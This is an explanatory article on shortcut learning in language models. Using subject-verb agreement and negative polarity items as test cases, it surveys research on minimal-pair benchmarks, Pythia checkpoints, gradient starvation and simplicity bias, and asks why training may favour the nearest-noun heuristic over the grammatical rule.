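# Shortcut learning in language models: how training produces plausible but wrong generalisations about grammar

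## What is a shortcut in a language model?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to learn rules that give the right answer on most of their training examples and the wrong one on the rest. Some of the clearest examples involve grammar in language models, which are networks that learn from text to predict the next word. An English verb agrees with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The subject usually comes right before the verb, so a model that made every verb agree with the nearest noun would rarely make a mistake. But it would wrongly choose "are" in "The key to the cabinets is on the table", because the nearest noun, "cabinets", is plural while the subject, "key", is singular.

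A language model that makes verbs agree with the nearest noun is using a shortcut, because the rule in speakers' grammar is that verbs agree with their subjects. Linguists and computer scientists want to know which of these two generalisations a model has learned, at what point in training it learned it, and whether one later replaces the other.

### Learning by predicting the next word

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics".) *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how such a model is trained. Its predictions start out no better than chance. After each prediction, the training program compares it with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that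 determine its output, so that the error would be smaller in the same context.

The measure of that error is the loss. For a single word it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word, a quantity also known as the word's surprisal. For a text of N words it is the average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Suppose the training text contains "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", and after "cabinet" the model gives "are" a probability of 0.05 and "is" a probability of 0.20. The loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. An adjustment that raises the probability of "are" to 0.10 lowers the loss to about 2.3. The word "is" counts only as one of many thousands of words that did not come next, with no extra penalty for being ungrammatical. Whatever the model learns about agreement, it has to learn from small differences in loss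 like this one.

A training step is one update of a model's parameters after it processes a batch of text. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters that the developers save at a given step. Much of the research on grammar in training relies on Pythia, a family of 16 open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained each model for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which is about 2.1 million tokens per step and 300 billion in total. They released 154 checkpoints per model: the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step. The closely spaced early checkpoints are useful because some grammatical behaviour changes quickly at the start of training. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, saw sharp changes in how models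 handle "is" and "are" between roughly steps 128 and 512, within the first 0.5% of training. Anyone can load a checkpoint from that period and compare how it and the finished model handle the same sentence.

### Two places where rule and shortcut part

Agreement is the older test case. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) chose it in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* because the rule depends on sentence structure, not word order. Any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, including other nouns. An intervening noun that differs in number from the subject is called an attractor because it can draw the verb into agreeing with it. People also make this mistake in speech and writing.

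The other test case concerns words such as "ever", "any" and "anymore". Linguists call them negative polarity items, or NPIs: they need a licensor, another expression that makes them acceptable, and the typical licensor is a negation. "No students have ever lived here" is fine and "Most students have ever lived here" is not. But a negation somewhere in the sentence is not enough, as two sentences of the kind that Paape (2026), in *What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions*, put to the Pythia models make plain:

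- No shareholders that the executives misled have ever filed a suit.
- The shareholders that no executives misled have ever filed a suit.

The first is grammatical. The second is not, although readers often fail to notice. Both contain "no", and in both it comes before "ever". What differs is its scope, the part of the sentence over which the negation holds. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, give the condition in terms of the tree of nested phrases that linguists draw for a sentence: the node directly above the negative phrase must also have the NPI somewhere beneath it. In the good sentence the negative phrase is the whole subject, "no shareholders that the executives misled". The next node up is the full sentence, and "ever" is in it. In the bad one the negative phrase is "no executives", the next node up belongs to the relative clause, and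 that clause is over before "ever" arrives. (This is a first approximation. Questions and the word "only" also license NPIs, as in "Should Monica ever grin?")

A model could succeed here by using the shortcut "there is a negation somewhere in the sentence", as Paape words it, or by looking for a nearby negation.

The two cases are useful because the shortcut seldom fails. Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the nouns of each sentence, in order, and it still predicted the number of the verb correctly about 95 per cent of the time. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that 71,704 of the roughly 1.58 million sentences in the corpus that Linzen's team had collected, or about 4.5 per cent, contain between one and four attractors. On the other 95 per cent or so, "agree with the nearest noun" and "agree with the subject" give the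 same verb, so ordinary text provides very little evidence of which rule a model uses. Sentences that distinguish the two rules are rare, but an experimenter can write as many as needed by making each noun singular or plural independently of the other.

| Opening of the sentence | Rule | Nearest noun | Always the more frequent form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet … | is | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets … | is | are (wrong) | is |
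| The keys to the cabinet … | are | is (wrong) | is (wrong) |
| The keys to the cabinets … | are | are | is (wrong) |

The last column shows an even cruder shortcut, which is to give "is" a higher probability than "are" everywhere. Because "is" occurs more often in English text, a model that has learned no grammar can do fairly well this way. Both shortcuts score 50 per cent on these four openings, the same as random guessing, so distinguishing them requires comparing the individual rows.

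### Random error, memory and a weak rule

A model can get a verb wrong without using a shortcut. If it were guessing, it would be wrong about half the time in every row of the table. The nearest-noun shortcut is wrong whenever the last noun before the verb is an attractor, and right otherwise. This gives a simple test that works for any model, because guessing does not produce scores reliably below 50 per cent. The language model that Linzen and colleagues trained did worse than chance on the sentences with the most attractors, and they concluded that attractors were pushing its predictions the wrong way. Their model was an LSTM, a kind of network that the Transformer has since replaced. The result does not carry over directly to Transformers, because Millière cites near-perfect scores on the same task for BERT, an early and fairly small Transformer.

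A shortcut differs from memorisation because it applies to sentences the model has never seen. A model that had merely stored its training sentences would have no basis for handling a new one. Marvin and Linzen's simplest model came close to pure memorisation. It was a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it by counting how often such sequences occur in a corpus, here 90 million words of Wikipedia. It reached only 79 per cent on pairs as easy as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh", because some of the combinations of subject and verb never occurred in the corpus. For those it relied on a shortcut, choosing whichever form of the verb was more frequent.

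Researchers can prevent a model from relying on memorised word combinations by testing it on nonsense sentences. Millière describes a 2018 experiment in which Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical form. The accuracy of their recurrent networks fell only slightly. Memorised word combinations cannot explain that result, but a shortcut might, since the nearest noun is as easy to find in a nonsense sentence as in a real one.

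A shortcut is hardest to distinguish from the correct rule applied unreliably. A model might follow the correct rule but lose track of the subject when other words intervene. Any intervening noun should then increase errors, whatever its number. Linzen and colleagues also trained a network directly to predict the verb's number. For singular subjects, its error rate was 0.4 per cent with no intervening noun, 0.7 per cent when the last intervening noun was also singular, and 6.5 per cent when that noun was plural. The error rate therefore depended much more on the noun's number than on its presence. Michaelov and Arnett interpreted this kind of unevenness in language models as a possible sign of surface heuristics in place of a general rule.

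This evidence is only suggestive. An error rate of 6.5 per cent is far below the 100 per cent that the pure nearest-noun shortcut would produce, so this network had learned something close to the rule, though the attractor still influenced its choice of verb. A speaker who occasionally says "the key to the cabinets are" is presumably in the same position. A model can use both the rule and the shortcut, and the practical question is how much weight each has at a given checkpoint.

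### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

Average loss is a poor guide to whether a model relies on a shortcut, because the difficult sentences that would reveal one are too rare to affect the average much. Marvin and Linzen cite a comparison in which one network predicted text slightly better overall than another but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement sentences.

The usual remedy is to test the model on a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of them grammatical. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. To compare the sentences, researchers add up the logarithms of the token probabilities (log-probabilities) in each one. When the sentences are identical up to the verb, researchers can compare the probabilities of the two verb forms alone. Sentences beginning "No students have ever" and "Most students have ever"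 differ at the first word, so Marvin and Linzen compare the complete sentences. This method avoids asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical, which would also test its ability to talk about grammar.

The best-known collection of such pairs is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated it from templates written by linguists, with a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, in 12 categories. Six of the sets test subject-verb agreement and seven test NPIs. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Individual human judges agreed with the labels 88.6 per cent of the time.

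The LSTM that Warstadt and colleagues tested scored 100 per cent on one of the benchmark's NPI sets and 23 per cent on another. The first set tests only whether a licensor is present, pairing "Those banks had not ever lied" with the unacceptable "Those banks had really ever lied". The second puts "not" in both sentences and varies its position, so that the unacceptable sentence in one pair is "Those turtles that are not boring April could ever break those couches". Anyone who had looked at the first set alone would have concluded that the model had learned the rule. But the low score on the second may owe as much to word frequency as to any mistake about negation, because "could ever" is a common sequence of words and "could not ever" is a rare one.

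The turtles also illustrate a criticism of BLiMP in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), that its templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the second point, arguing that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so oddness should not decide between them. A more serious worry for the study of shortcuts is that a model may not need the rule to pass some sets. A 5-gram model scored 79.5 per cent on irregular verb forms and 60.3 on agreement. Warstadt and colleagues stress its low overall score of 61.2, which suggests that a model cannot solve BLiMP as a whole from local word sequences. Michaelov and Arnett instead stress the individual sets where it does well, since a larger model could also pass those from local word sequences.

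### Where the idea comes from

The term "shortcut learning" comes from work on classifiers, networks that sort images or texts into categories. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used it to group failures that researchers had described under many names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's involuntary cues. One network recognised cows by the grass they stood on and failed with cows on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken them. Text classifiers had the same problem. BERT did better than chance at identifying the right line of argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not". Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*,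 report that BERT's accuracy on language-understanding tasks can fall by more than 20 per cent when the test data come from a different source than the training data.

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitted and intended solutions. An overfitted solution works on the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails when the conditions change. The intended solution still works after the change. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much the same sense, for correlations in the training data that may not hold later. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that there is no agreed formal definition: some researchers define shortcuts by their failure to generalise, others by their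 sensitivity to small changes in the input.

Grammar fits the older definition imperfectly. In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network is trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always sit in one pair of corners and the moons in the other. It learns to use position, and nothing in its training data could have shown that shape was what mattered. English text, however, contains evidence for the grammatical rule from the beginning of training. A few sentences in every hundred contain attractors, and each of these is evidence against the nearest-noun shortcut, so a model that relies on the shortcut has a higher loss.

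Paape suggests that language models "need to be efficient encoders" and may therefore take shortcuts during training that lead to statistically plausible but incorrect generalisations. The suggestion comes in the discussion of experiments on "ever" and related constructions. These experiments compared models of different sizes and checkpoints from different stages of training, but did not measure or manipulate efficiency.

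## Why would training favour a shortcut over the rule?

Paape's suggestion that language models must be efficient encoders doesn't specify which kind of efficiency matters. Training might favour a shortcut because it matches the most common patterns in the text, because a network can compute it more easily, or because it uses fewer of the model's parameters. The network might also learn the shortcut first, which would remove most of the error that would otherwise have taught it the rule. The term "training efficiency pressure" covers all four explanations, but they rest on different evidence and can make different predictions. For instance, if training favours shortcuts because parameters are scarce, larger models should rely on them less, whereas an explanation based on frequency gives no particular reason to expect that.

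All four work through the gradient, which measures, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step moves the parameters slightly down this slope, and generally further where it is steeper. The procedure includes no separate search for rules of grammar, so the model learns a generalisation only if these steps lead to it.

### Frequent patterns dominate the average

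The loss is an average over words, so a pattern affects an update in proportion to how often it occurs and how much error it still causes. Some illustrative figures give a sense of scale. Suppose that the nearest noun gives the right verb number 95 per cent of the time, which is close to the figure for the corpus of Linzen and colleagues. Suppose also that singular and plural verbs are equally common, and that the only uncertainty at each verb is its number. A model that guesses has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats per verb (a nat is the unit of surprisal when the logarithm is the natural one). A model that uses the nearest noun, and is calibrated, gives the verb form matching that noun a probability of exactly 0.95. Its loss is

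$$-(0.95 \ln 0.95 + 0.05 \ln 0.05) \approx 0.199$$

A model that applied the rule perfectly would have zero loss. If one word in twenty is a verb of this kind, the losses compare as follows.

| Strategy (illustrative figures) | Loss per verb, in nats | Loss per word of text, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.693 | 0.035 |
| Agree with the nearest noun, calibrated | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| Agree with the subject | 0 | 0 |

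The shortcut removes about 71 per cent of the loss, and the rule can remove only about another 0.01 nats per word of text.

That saving is small even though evidence for the rule is not scarce. On the same assumptions, and treating tokens as words, the 2.1 million tokens of a Pythia training step contain about 105,000 of these verbs, and the nearest noun gives the wrong answer for about 5,000 of them. The effect of those 5,000 is mixed with that of two million other predictions, many of which offer larger savings.

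Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version of the frequency effect for a very simple classifier with one hidden layer and two classes, each consisting of a single example repeated many times. If the two example vectors have equal magnitude, the time needed to reach a given accuracy on a class is roughly inversely proportional to that class's share of the data. A class with 90 per cent of the examples reaches that accuracy about nine times sooner than a class with 10 per cent. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that language models also learn frequent tokens earlier and rare tokens substantially later. This finding is a correlation, and rare tokens differ from common ones in more than their frequency.

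However, frequency does not easily explain the nearest-noun shortcut. "The verb agrees with its subject" is true of more sentences than "the verb agrees with the nearest noun", because it also holds in the 5 per cent where the two give different verb forms. If training favoured whichever generalisation was true most often, it would favour the rule.

### Some features are easier to extract

A network can often predict the same word in several ways. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) lists memorised phrases, syntactic templates, style and topic among the possibilities, and argues that a low loss on an example means the model has found the easiest one.

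Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the agreement example, the nearest noun has a predictivity of 95 per cent, and the subject's number has a predictivity of 100 per cent. The nearest noun is presumably more available, though, because it is often only a word or two back, while finding the subject requires working out which of several nouns the rest of the phrase depends on.

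To study the two properties independently, Hermann and colleagues built artificial data. Each example belonged to one of two classes and contained two noisy clues to its class, a core feature and a shortcut feature. They multiplied each clue by a chosen factor before mixing both into a list of 100 numbers. A larger factor made a clue more available without making it more informative. The core feature indicated the right class 90 per cent of the time. Because the shortcut also carried information, some use of it was statistically justified, so they compared each network with an optimal classifier and counted only excess use of the shortcut as bias.

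When the two features were equally reliable, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less reliable. For example, a shortcut that was right 85 per cent of the time produced a bias when it was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. An image network that classified pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square showed the same effect. It relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the class better.

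Hermann and colleagues also have a proof, for networks with one hidden layer. A linear network, which can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, has no bias towards available features. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, does have one, and its direction is the sign of

$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2)$$

Here *a* is a feature's availability and *μ* is a number that grows with its predictivity. A positive sign means a bias towards the more available feature. If the two features are equally predictive, the sign is positive whenever their availabilities differ. If they aren't, the bias still favours the more available feature as long as its product *aμ* is larger, so enough availability can make up for low predictivity. The proof assumes an extremely wide network and data with little spread, and approximates part of the calculation with a polynomial.

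None of this involved language. The nearest evidence for language comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) summarises experiments from the same year on how much fine-tuning data a model needs before it relies on a relevant feature instead of a spurious one. The amount was related to how easy the two features were to extract relative to each other. According to *MultiContrievers* (2024), the relevant features included subject-verb agreement, which the models needed to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and the models relied on spurious features that were very easy to extract. But these models had already learned a good deal of grammar before the experiments began, so the results don't show whether ease of extraction also determines what a model learns from scratch.

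Murali, Puli and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics* that an unreliable correlation becomes a shortcut only if it is easier than the core feature. This claim is informative only if ease is measured independently of which feature the network ended up using. For medical and other images, they looked for features that a network's early layers learn early in training. For grammar, the argument would be circular if we called the nearest noun easy simply because models use it.

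### A successful shortcut leaves less to learn from

Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way learning one feature can hinder the learning of another. Suppose that every example of a class contains one feature, and a tenth of them also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so the presence of either identifies the class. The network learns the common feature first. Once it uses that feature to classify the examples correctly, their error shrinks, and so does the gradient they contribute. This includes the examples with the rare feature, so little gradient remains for learning it.

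They proved a limit on how much the network can learn about the rare feature. Under their assumptions, if the rare feature occurs in a fraction λ of the class, the log-odds the network gives the class given only that feature are at most λ times the log-odds given only the common one. With λ at 0.1, a network that gives the class a probability of 99.99 per cent from the common feature alone gives it at most 72 per cent from the rare one alone.

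In an accompanying experiment, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every photograph of a dog in a training set and darkened every photograph of a cat. A standard network learned to separate the altered pictures perfectly but scored 43.2 per cent on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. They attribute this to frequency, since the brightness cue was present in every picture and features such as whiskers in fewer. But brightness is also far easier to extract than whiskers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of frequency and availability.

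Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the idea a formal definition. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network with a weaker response to feature 2:

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Here *s₁* is the strength of feature 1 and *z₂** is the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. They proved that this happens when one feature is stronger than the other and their learning is coupled. The proof covers two features, two classes and a network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this sense mixes predictivity with availability.

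In the same paper, Pezeshki and colleagues show that a small change in the data can make a network learn a shortcut. They trained a network to separate two crescents of points in a plane, and it learned a curved boundary that used both dimensions. When they moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal dimension. Longer training and several standard remedies made no difference.

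In agreement, unlike in these cases, the shortcut has exceptions, and the illustrative figures show how much they matter. Suppose that a model already has some internal signal for the number of the subject, and a parameter that links this signal to the choice of verb. The slope for that parameter is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong verb form, averaged over all verbs. For a model that guesses, the average is 0.5. After the model has learned the calibrated shortcut, it is

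$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

So the shortcut reduces the gradient towards the rule to about a fifth of its earlier size. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the few sentences where the shortcut fails.

Sentences where the shortcut fails may not be enough to teach a model the rule. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked why models use a shortcut even when another feature predicts the answer perfectly, so that the shortcut adds no information. (Agreement is roughly like this, because the nearest noun is irrelevant once the number of the subject is known.) They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always gave the correct label. Another, ten times as large, gave it 90 per cent of the time, and the rest were noise. The model reached 100 per cent accuracy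 on the training examples, with a loss of around one billionth, but scored below 40 per cent on test data where the shortcut was usually wrong. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the exceptions using their noise inputs.

Puli and colleagues' explanation depends on margins. An example's margin is the score the model gives to the correct label, which is positive if the model is right and larger if it is more confident. When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on the usual loss tends towards the solution that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. Because the shortcut input is ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 on it adds as much to the score as a weight of 1 on the perfect input. They proved that such a solution relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if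 the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the examples, there is enough noise for the model to memorise them by, and the shortcut input is large enough.

Puli and colleagues report shortcut learning of this kind in neural networks too, but it is doubtful how far the proof applies to language models. The proof requires a loss that training can drive to zero, and no model can predict every next word with certainty. It also requires memorisation to be useful, but a language model that sees most of its text only once gains little from memorising one sentence with an attractor, since the next one will be different.

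### Resting on a plateau

The estimate that a fifth of the gradient survives assumed that the model already had a signal for the subject's number. Early in training it may have none. Suppose everything the model computes about the verb depends only on the nearest noun, and after a plural noun it gives "are" a probability of 0.95. In 95 per cent of these cases the next word is "are", and the update raises that probability in proportion to the remaining error of 0.05. In the other 5 per cent the next word is "is", and the update lowers it in proportion to an error of 0.95. The two effects, 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.05 × 0.95, cancel, so the average update to every parameter is zero even though the model is wrong about one verb in twenty. To improve, the model first has to begin computing something about the other nouns.

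*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) proved a general result of this kind. Its models learn to predict sequences in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. The probabilities differ between sequences, so a model has to estimate them from the sequence it is given. If each token depends on the two before it, the right method is to find earlier places where the same two tokens occurred and count which tokens followed. A model could instead match only the last token, which uses too little context but still beats guessing.

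Their starting point is a formula for the gradient with respect to any parameter *θᵢ*:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\langle\, p_\theta(x) - p(\cdot \mid x),\; \partial_{\theta_i} \log p_\theta(x) \Big\rangle$$

The first term is the residual, the difference between the model's probabilities for the next token and the true ones. The second is the score, which measures how the model's log-probabilities respond to a change in the parameter. The brackets multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results, and the expectation averages over sequences. Suppose the score depends only on the last few tokens, and the model's predictions are correct on average given those tokens. Then sequences that end in the same tokens have the same score and their residuals average to zero, so the gradient is zero. This is the cancellation in the agreement example. Varre and colleagues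 extend the condition to models that depend on any subset of the earlier tokens, which brings it closer to the nearest-noun case.

They then showed that a transformer can be in such a state. For each context that is too short, they constructed parameter values that carry out the corresponding count, and proved that the gradient there shrinks towards zero as the sequences and the parameters grow. Because the gradient reaches zero only in the limit, they call these points near-stationary. The proof is for a simplified transformer with two attention layers and no other processing layers, and for the loss averaged over all possible sequences instead of a finite sample.

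The theorem describes particular points but doesn't establish whether training will reach them or how long it will stay there. Varre and colleagues examined this by training the simplified model on sequences built from five symbols, in which each token depended on the previous two. The loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus. At first, both attention heads (the components that select earlier tokens) spread their attention evenly over the sequence. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, and finally one switched to the token before that.

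A plateau could mean that the shortcut is delaying the rule, or just that the rule takes that long to learn. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* by removing the shortcut. They trained small transformers on sequences made up of two or three different symbols, where each symbol depended on the one before. The models first made uniform predictions, then predicted from how often each symbol had occurred in the sequence, and then switched rapidly to the correct method. When the researchers made symbol frequencies useless in the training sequences, the models found the correct method sooner, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. Edelman and colleagues suggest that the simpler solution may delay the right one, but they also mention theoretical work by Abbe and colleagues in which simple partial solutions speed up learning.

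Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where a shortcut seems to help. They trained transformers to say whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was to answer according to the largest number. Chou and Hoang varied how often this gave the right answer in training, and counted a run as successful if the model at some point got every example right on a test where the shortcut was always wrong. Each figure below comes from 30 runs.

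| How often the shortcut is right in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 33% of runs succeed | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Making the shortcut more accurate made the two-layer model more likely to learn the rule. Chou and Hoang suggest that once the model has mastered the shortcut, the examples that follow it have almost no loss left and contribute almost no gradient, so the exceptions dominate the gradient. When the shortcut was right 90 per cent of the time, they measured about 9 to 17 times as much gradient from the exceptions as from the other examples.

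The mechanism is the same as in gradient starvation but the outcome is the opposite, and the difference seems to depend on whether the training data contain exceptions. Text does contain them, which should favour the rule. But a large ratio isn't enough, since the one-layer model had a ratio of 8.8 and didn't learn the rule in any run. A calibrated shortcut that is right 90 per cent of the time gives a ratio of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9, just by being at equilibrium, as in the cancellation above. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational and leave direct interventions for later work.

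### Cheap encodings and limited capacity

The one-layer model may have stayed with the shortcut because it had too little capacity for anything better. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make the cost of a generalisation explicit. They treat learning as compression in two parts, which is also the closest of these accounts to Paape's phrase about encoders. The total cost is the length of a description of the model plus the length of the data when encoded with its help:

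$$\text{total cost} = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{model})$$

A complex feature makes the description of the model longer and the description of the data shorter. The added length is fixed, while the reduction grows with every example, so an ideal compressor starts with a shortcut and switches to the complex feature once there is enough data for the reduction to exceed the added length. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks moved through features in the same order as ideal compressors on a partly artificial benchmark.

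The illustrative figures from agreement suggest that a model should switch from the shortcut to the rule very early in training. Suppose the rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, or about 6,900 nats. If the rule reduces the loss by 0.199 nats per verb, the total reduction makes up for the longer description after about 35,000 verbs, or 700,000 words of text, which is less than a single Pythia training step. Even if the difference in description length were a hundred times larger, this would take only a few dozen steps. If a model still uses the shortcut long after that, the reason can't be that it has seen too little data to justify the longer description. Either training has not yet found the rule, or the model is so small that learning it would displace something more useful.

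Training may also favour simple solutions because more parameter settings produce them. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image networks on shapes whose colour, size, form and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. Three types of network relied overwhelmingly on colour. The researchers found that colour-based solutions took up far more of the space of possible parameter settings than solutions based on the other cues, so training that starts from a random point is more likely to reach one. They link this to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a pattern, since far more settings implement a simple function than a complicated one.

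Adding capacity does not always reduce reliance on shortcuts. Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks had a stronger shortcut bias, while Chou and Hoang found that a model needed a second layer to benefit from a strong shortcut. The results probably differ because the core feature in the first study was no harder to compute than the shortcut, so extra layers did not help. In the second, the sum of five numbers was harder to compute than the largest of them. Agreement looks more like the second case, since finding the subject takes more steps than finding the nearest noun.

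### Simple patterns or frequent ones?

Most of these accounts assume a simplicity bias, a tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) define simplicity by the statistics of the data. They conjecture a distributional simplicity bias, in which a classifier first separates its classes by their averages, then by how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later by relations among larger groups of inputs. They worked this out mathematically for a single artificial neuron.

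For larger networks, their evidence comes from training the same image classifier, from the same starting point, on either real photographs or artificial replacements. The crudest replacements reproduced only the averages and pairwise relations of each class, and would not look like pictures of anything to a person. Yet for about the first 50 training steps, the network trained on them recognised real photographs as well as the one trained on real photographs. Networks trained on two more realistic kinds of replacement did as well for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. So for about the first 50 steps, the network trained on real photographs used nothing finer than averages and pairwise relations.

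In text, n-gram frequencies correspond to averages and pairwise relations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the two as mathematically equivalent once a model represents tokens as vectors. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) measured a progression from shorter to longer n-grams in language models. On this theory, a model should learn that "are" often follows "cabinets" well before it learns to connect "are" with a "keys" several words back. It would therefore learn something like the nearest-noun shortcut before it learned the rule.

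In the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that the bias is towards patterns that occur disproportionately often in the training data, rather than towards simple ones. Simple patterns would then come first only because nature, or the way people collect data, makes them common. The paper presents this as a question for research, not a finding.

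Some evidence from language models fits that reading. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examines how models learn to compare two entities by some quantity. At each checkpoint, it tests how well three things predict the model's answers: how often each entity has occurred in training, the order in which the question mentions them, and their true values. Early in training, frequency is the best predictor, however much task data the training text contains. Models learn the correct method only when the task is common enough in that text. But frequency is also the simplest thing a model could learn about an entity, so the result fits both readings.

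An experimenter has to hold frequency constant and vary simplicity to separate the effects of the two. Scimeca and colleagues did this for images. Their cues occurred equally often and predicted the label equally well, but the networks still preferred colour, so frequency can't explain the preference. Hermann and colleagues likewise changed only the availability of a feature, and the networks' choices changed with it.

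For grammar, the answer may depend on the shortcut. If a model always prefers "is" to "are", the greater frequency of "is" is enough to explain it. Frequency is a less natural explanation for the nearest-noun shortcut, because the rule holds in more sentences. It works only if the frequent patterns are particular sequences such as "cabinets are", not general statements about nouns and verbs. But a preference for short, specific sequences over general statements is already a kind of simplicity bias. One could apply the design of Scimeca and colleagues here by removing every sentence with an attractor from the training text, so that the shortcut and the rule were both always right, and then testing the model on sentences with attractors. If it chose the nearest noun, the reason could not be that the shortcut had been right more often than the rule.

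## Do models first learn word frequencies and short word sequences?

Early in training, a language model's predictions closely resemble plain word frequencies. They then resemble predictions based on pairs of neighbouring words, and later on longer sequences. Researchers have found this order in networks of several designs and many sizes, and it fits the theory that models learn simple or frequent patterns first. Its implications for shortcuts are harder to settle, because predictions based on short word sequences are usually good.

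The baseline is an n-gram model, like the 5-gram model that Marvin and Linzen tested. A unigram model ignores context and predicts each word from its overall frequency, so it always prefers "is" to "are" because "is" is the more common word. A bigram model uses only the preceding word, so after "The keys to the cabinet" it would presumably choose "is" based on "cabinet". A 5-gram model uses the preceding four words, "keys to the cabinet", which are just enough to include the subject.

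### Frequencies, then pairs

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained two LSTMs and two Transformers and tracked the surprisal of 611 words that young children commonly learn. At the start, every word had the surprisal of a random guess. Many words then moved towards the surprisal they would have if the model predicted from word frequency alone. This made common words easier to predict, but the surprisal of "lollipop" rose above that of a random guess because the word is rarer than the average entry in the model's vocabulary.

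Word frequencies are informative, so any model that improves on random guessing will look somewhat more like a unigram model. The lollipop result is useful because this improvement can't explain a change that makes a prediction worse. Chang and Bergen also compared the models' full predictions with n-gram predictions, using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. All four models first approached the unigram distribution, then moved away from it towards the bigram distribution, and later moved away from that too. If the models had resembled n-gram models only because their predictions were improving, the resemblance should not have weakened while the predictions kept improving.

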